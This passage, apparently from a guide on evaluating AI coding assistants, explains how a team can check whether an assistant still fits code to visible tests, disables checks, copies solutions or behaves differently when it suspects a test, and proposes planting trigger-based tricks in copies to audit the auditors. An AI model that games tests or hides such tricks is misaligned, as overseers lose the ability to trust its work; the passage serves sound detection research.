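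Programs that weren't fitted to the visible tests also fail hidden tests sometimes. A route finder might pass all three visible tests but crash when no road connects the two towns. To estimate how often this happens, the team can have the assistant solve the same problems without seeing any tests, so it can't fit its code to them. Suppose 5 percent of these programs pass the three visible tests but fail the hidden ones, compared with 20 percent of programs written when the assistant could see the visible tests. The difference of 15 percentage points would probably come from fitting code to the tests.

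The other explanations for the detector's silence need different checks.

| Why the detector might be silent | What the team can try | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses the trick in a new form | Hidden tests | Code passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones |
| It dropped the trick only on familiar kinds of problem | Longer projects and other programming languages | More hidden-test failures there |
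| It drops the trick when it suspects a test | Jobs from real users who have agreed to take part | More hidden-test failures than on the team's own problems |
| It has moved to another shortcut | Transcripts, and tasks whose tests contradict the instructions | Disabled checks, copied solutions, or a pass on an impossible task |
| The training problems became too easy | Harder problems | The gap between visible and hidden tests grows |
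| The detector got worse | Old examples of the trick that the team has saved | Fewer alarms than before |
| The trick became rare | A larger sample of answers | At least one clear case |

For the last row, a random sample of 300 answers would be a reasonable start. If the assistant still used the trick in 1 percent of its answers, a sample of that size would have only about a 5 percent chance of containing no examples of it.

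The team should also test its auditors. It could take copies of the assistant from before the penalty and train some of them to use stored answers, fitted formulas or disabled checks on problems that contain a particular feature, such as a certain town name. It would then put every copy through the same penalty training until the detector stopped flagging them. The people who planted the tricks could use the town name to confirm which tricks had survived. Colleagues who didn't know about the town name would audit the copies with surviving tricks along with some clean ones. The share of faulty copies they cleared would give a rough false-pass rate for a system that had been through this training.

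The team uses the reserved problems last. If the assistant does badly on them, the team can study the failures and retrain it, but will need a new set of problems before claiming again that the trick is gone.
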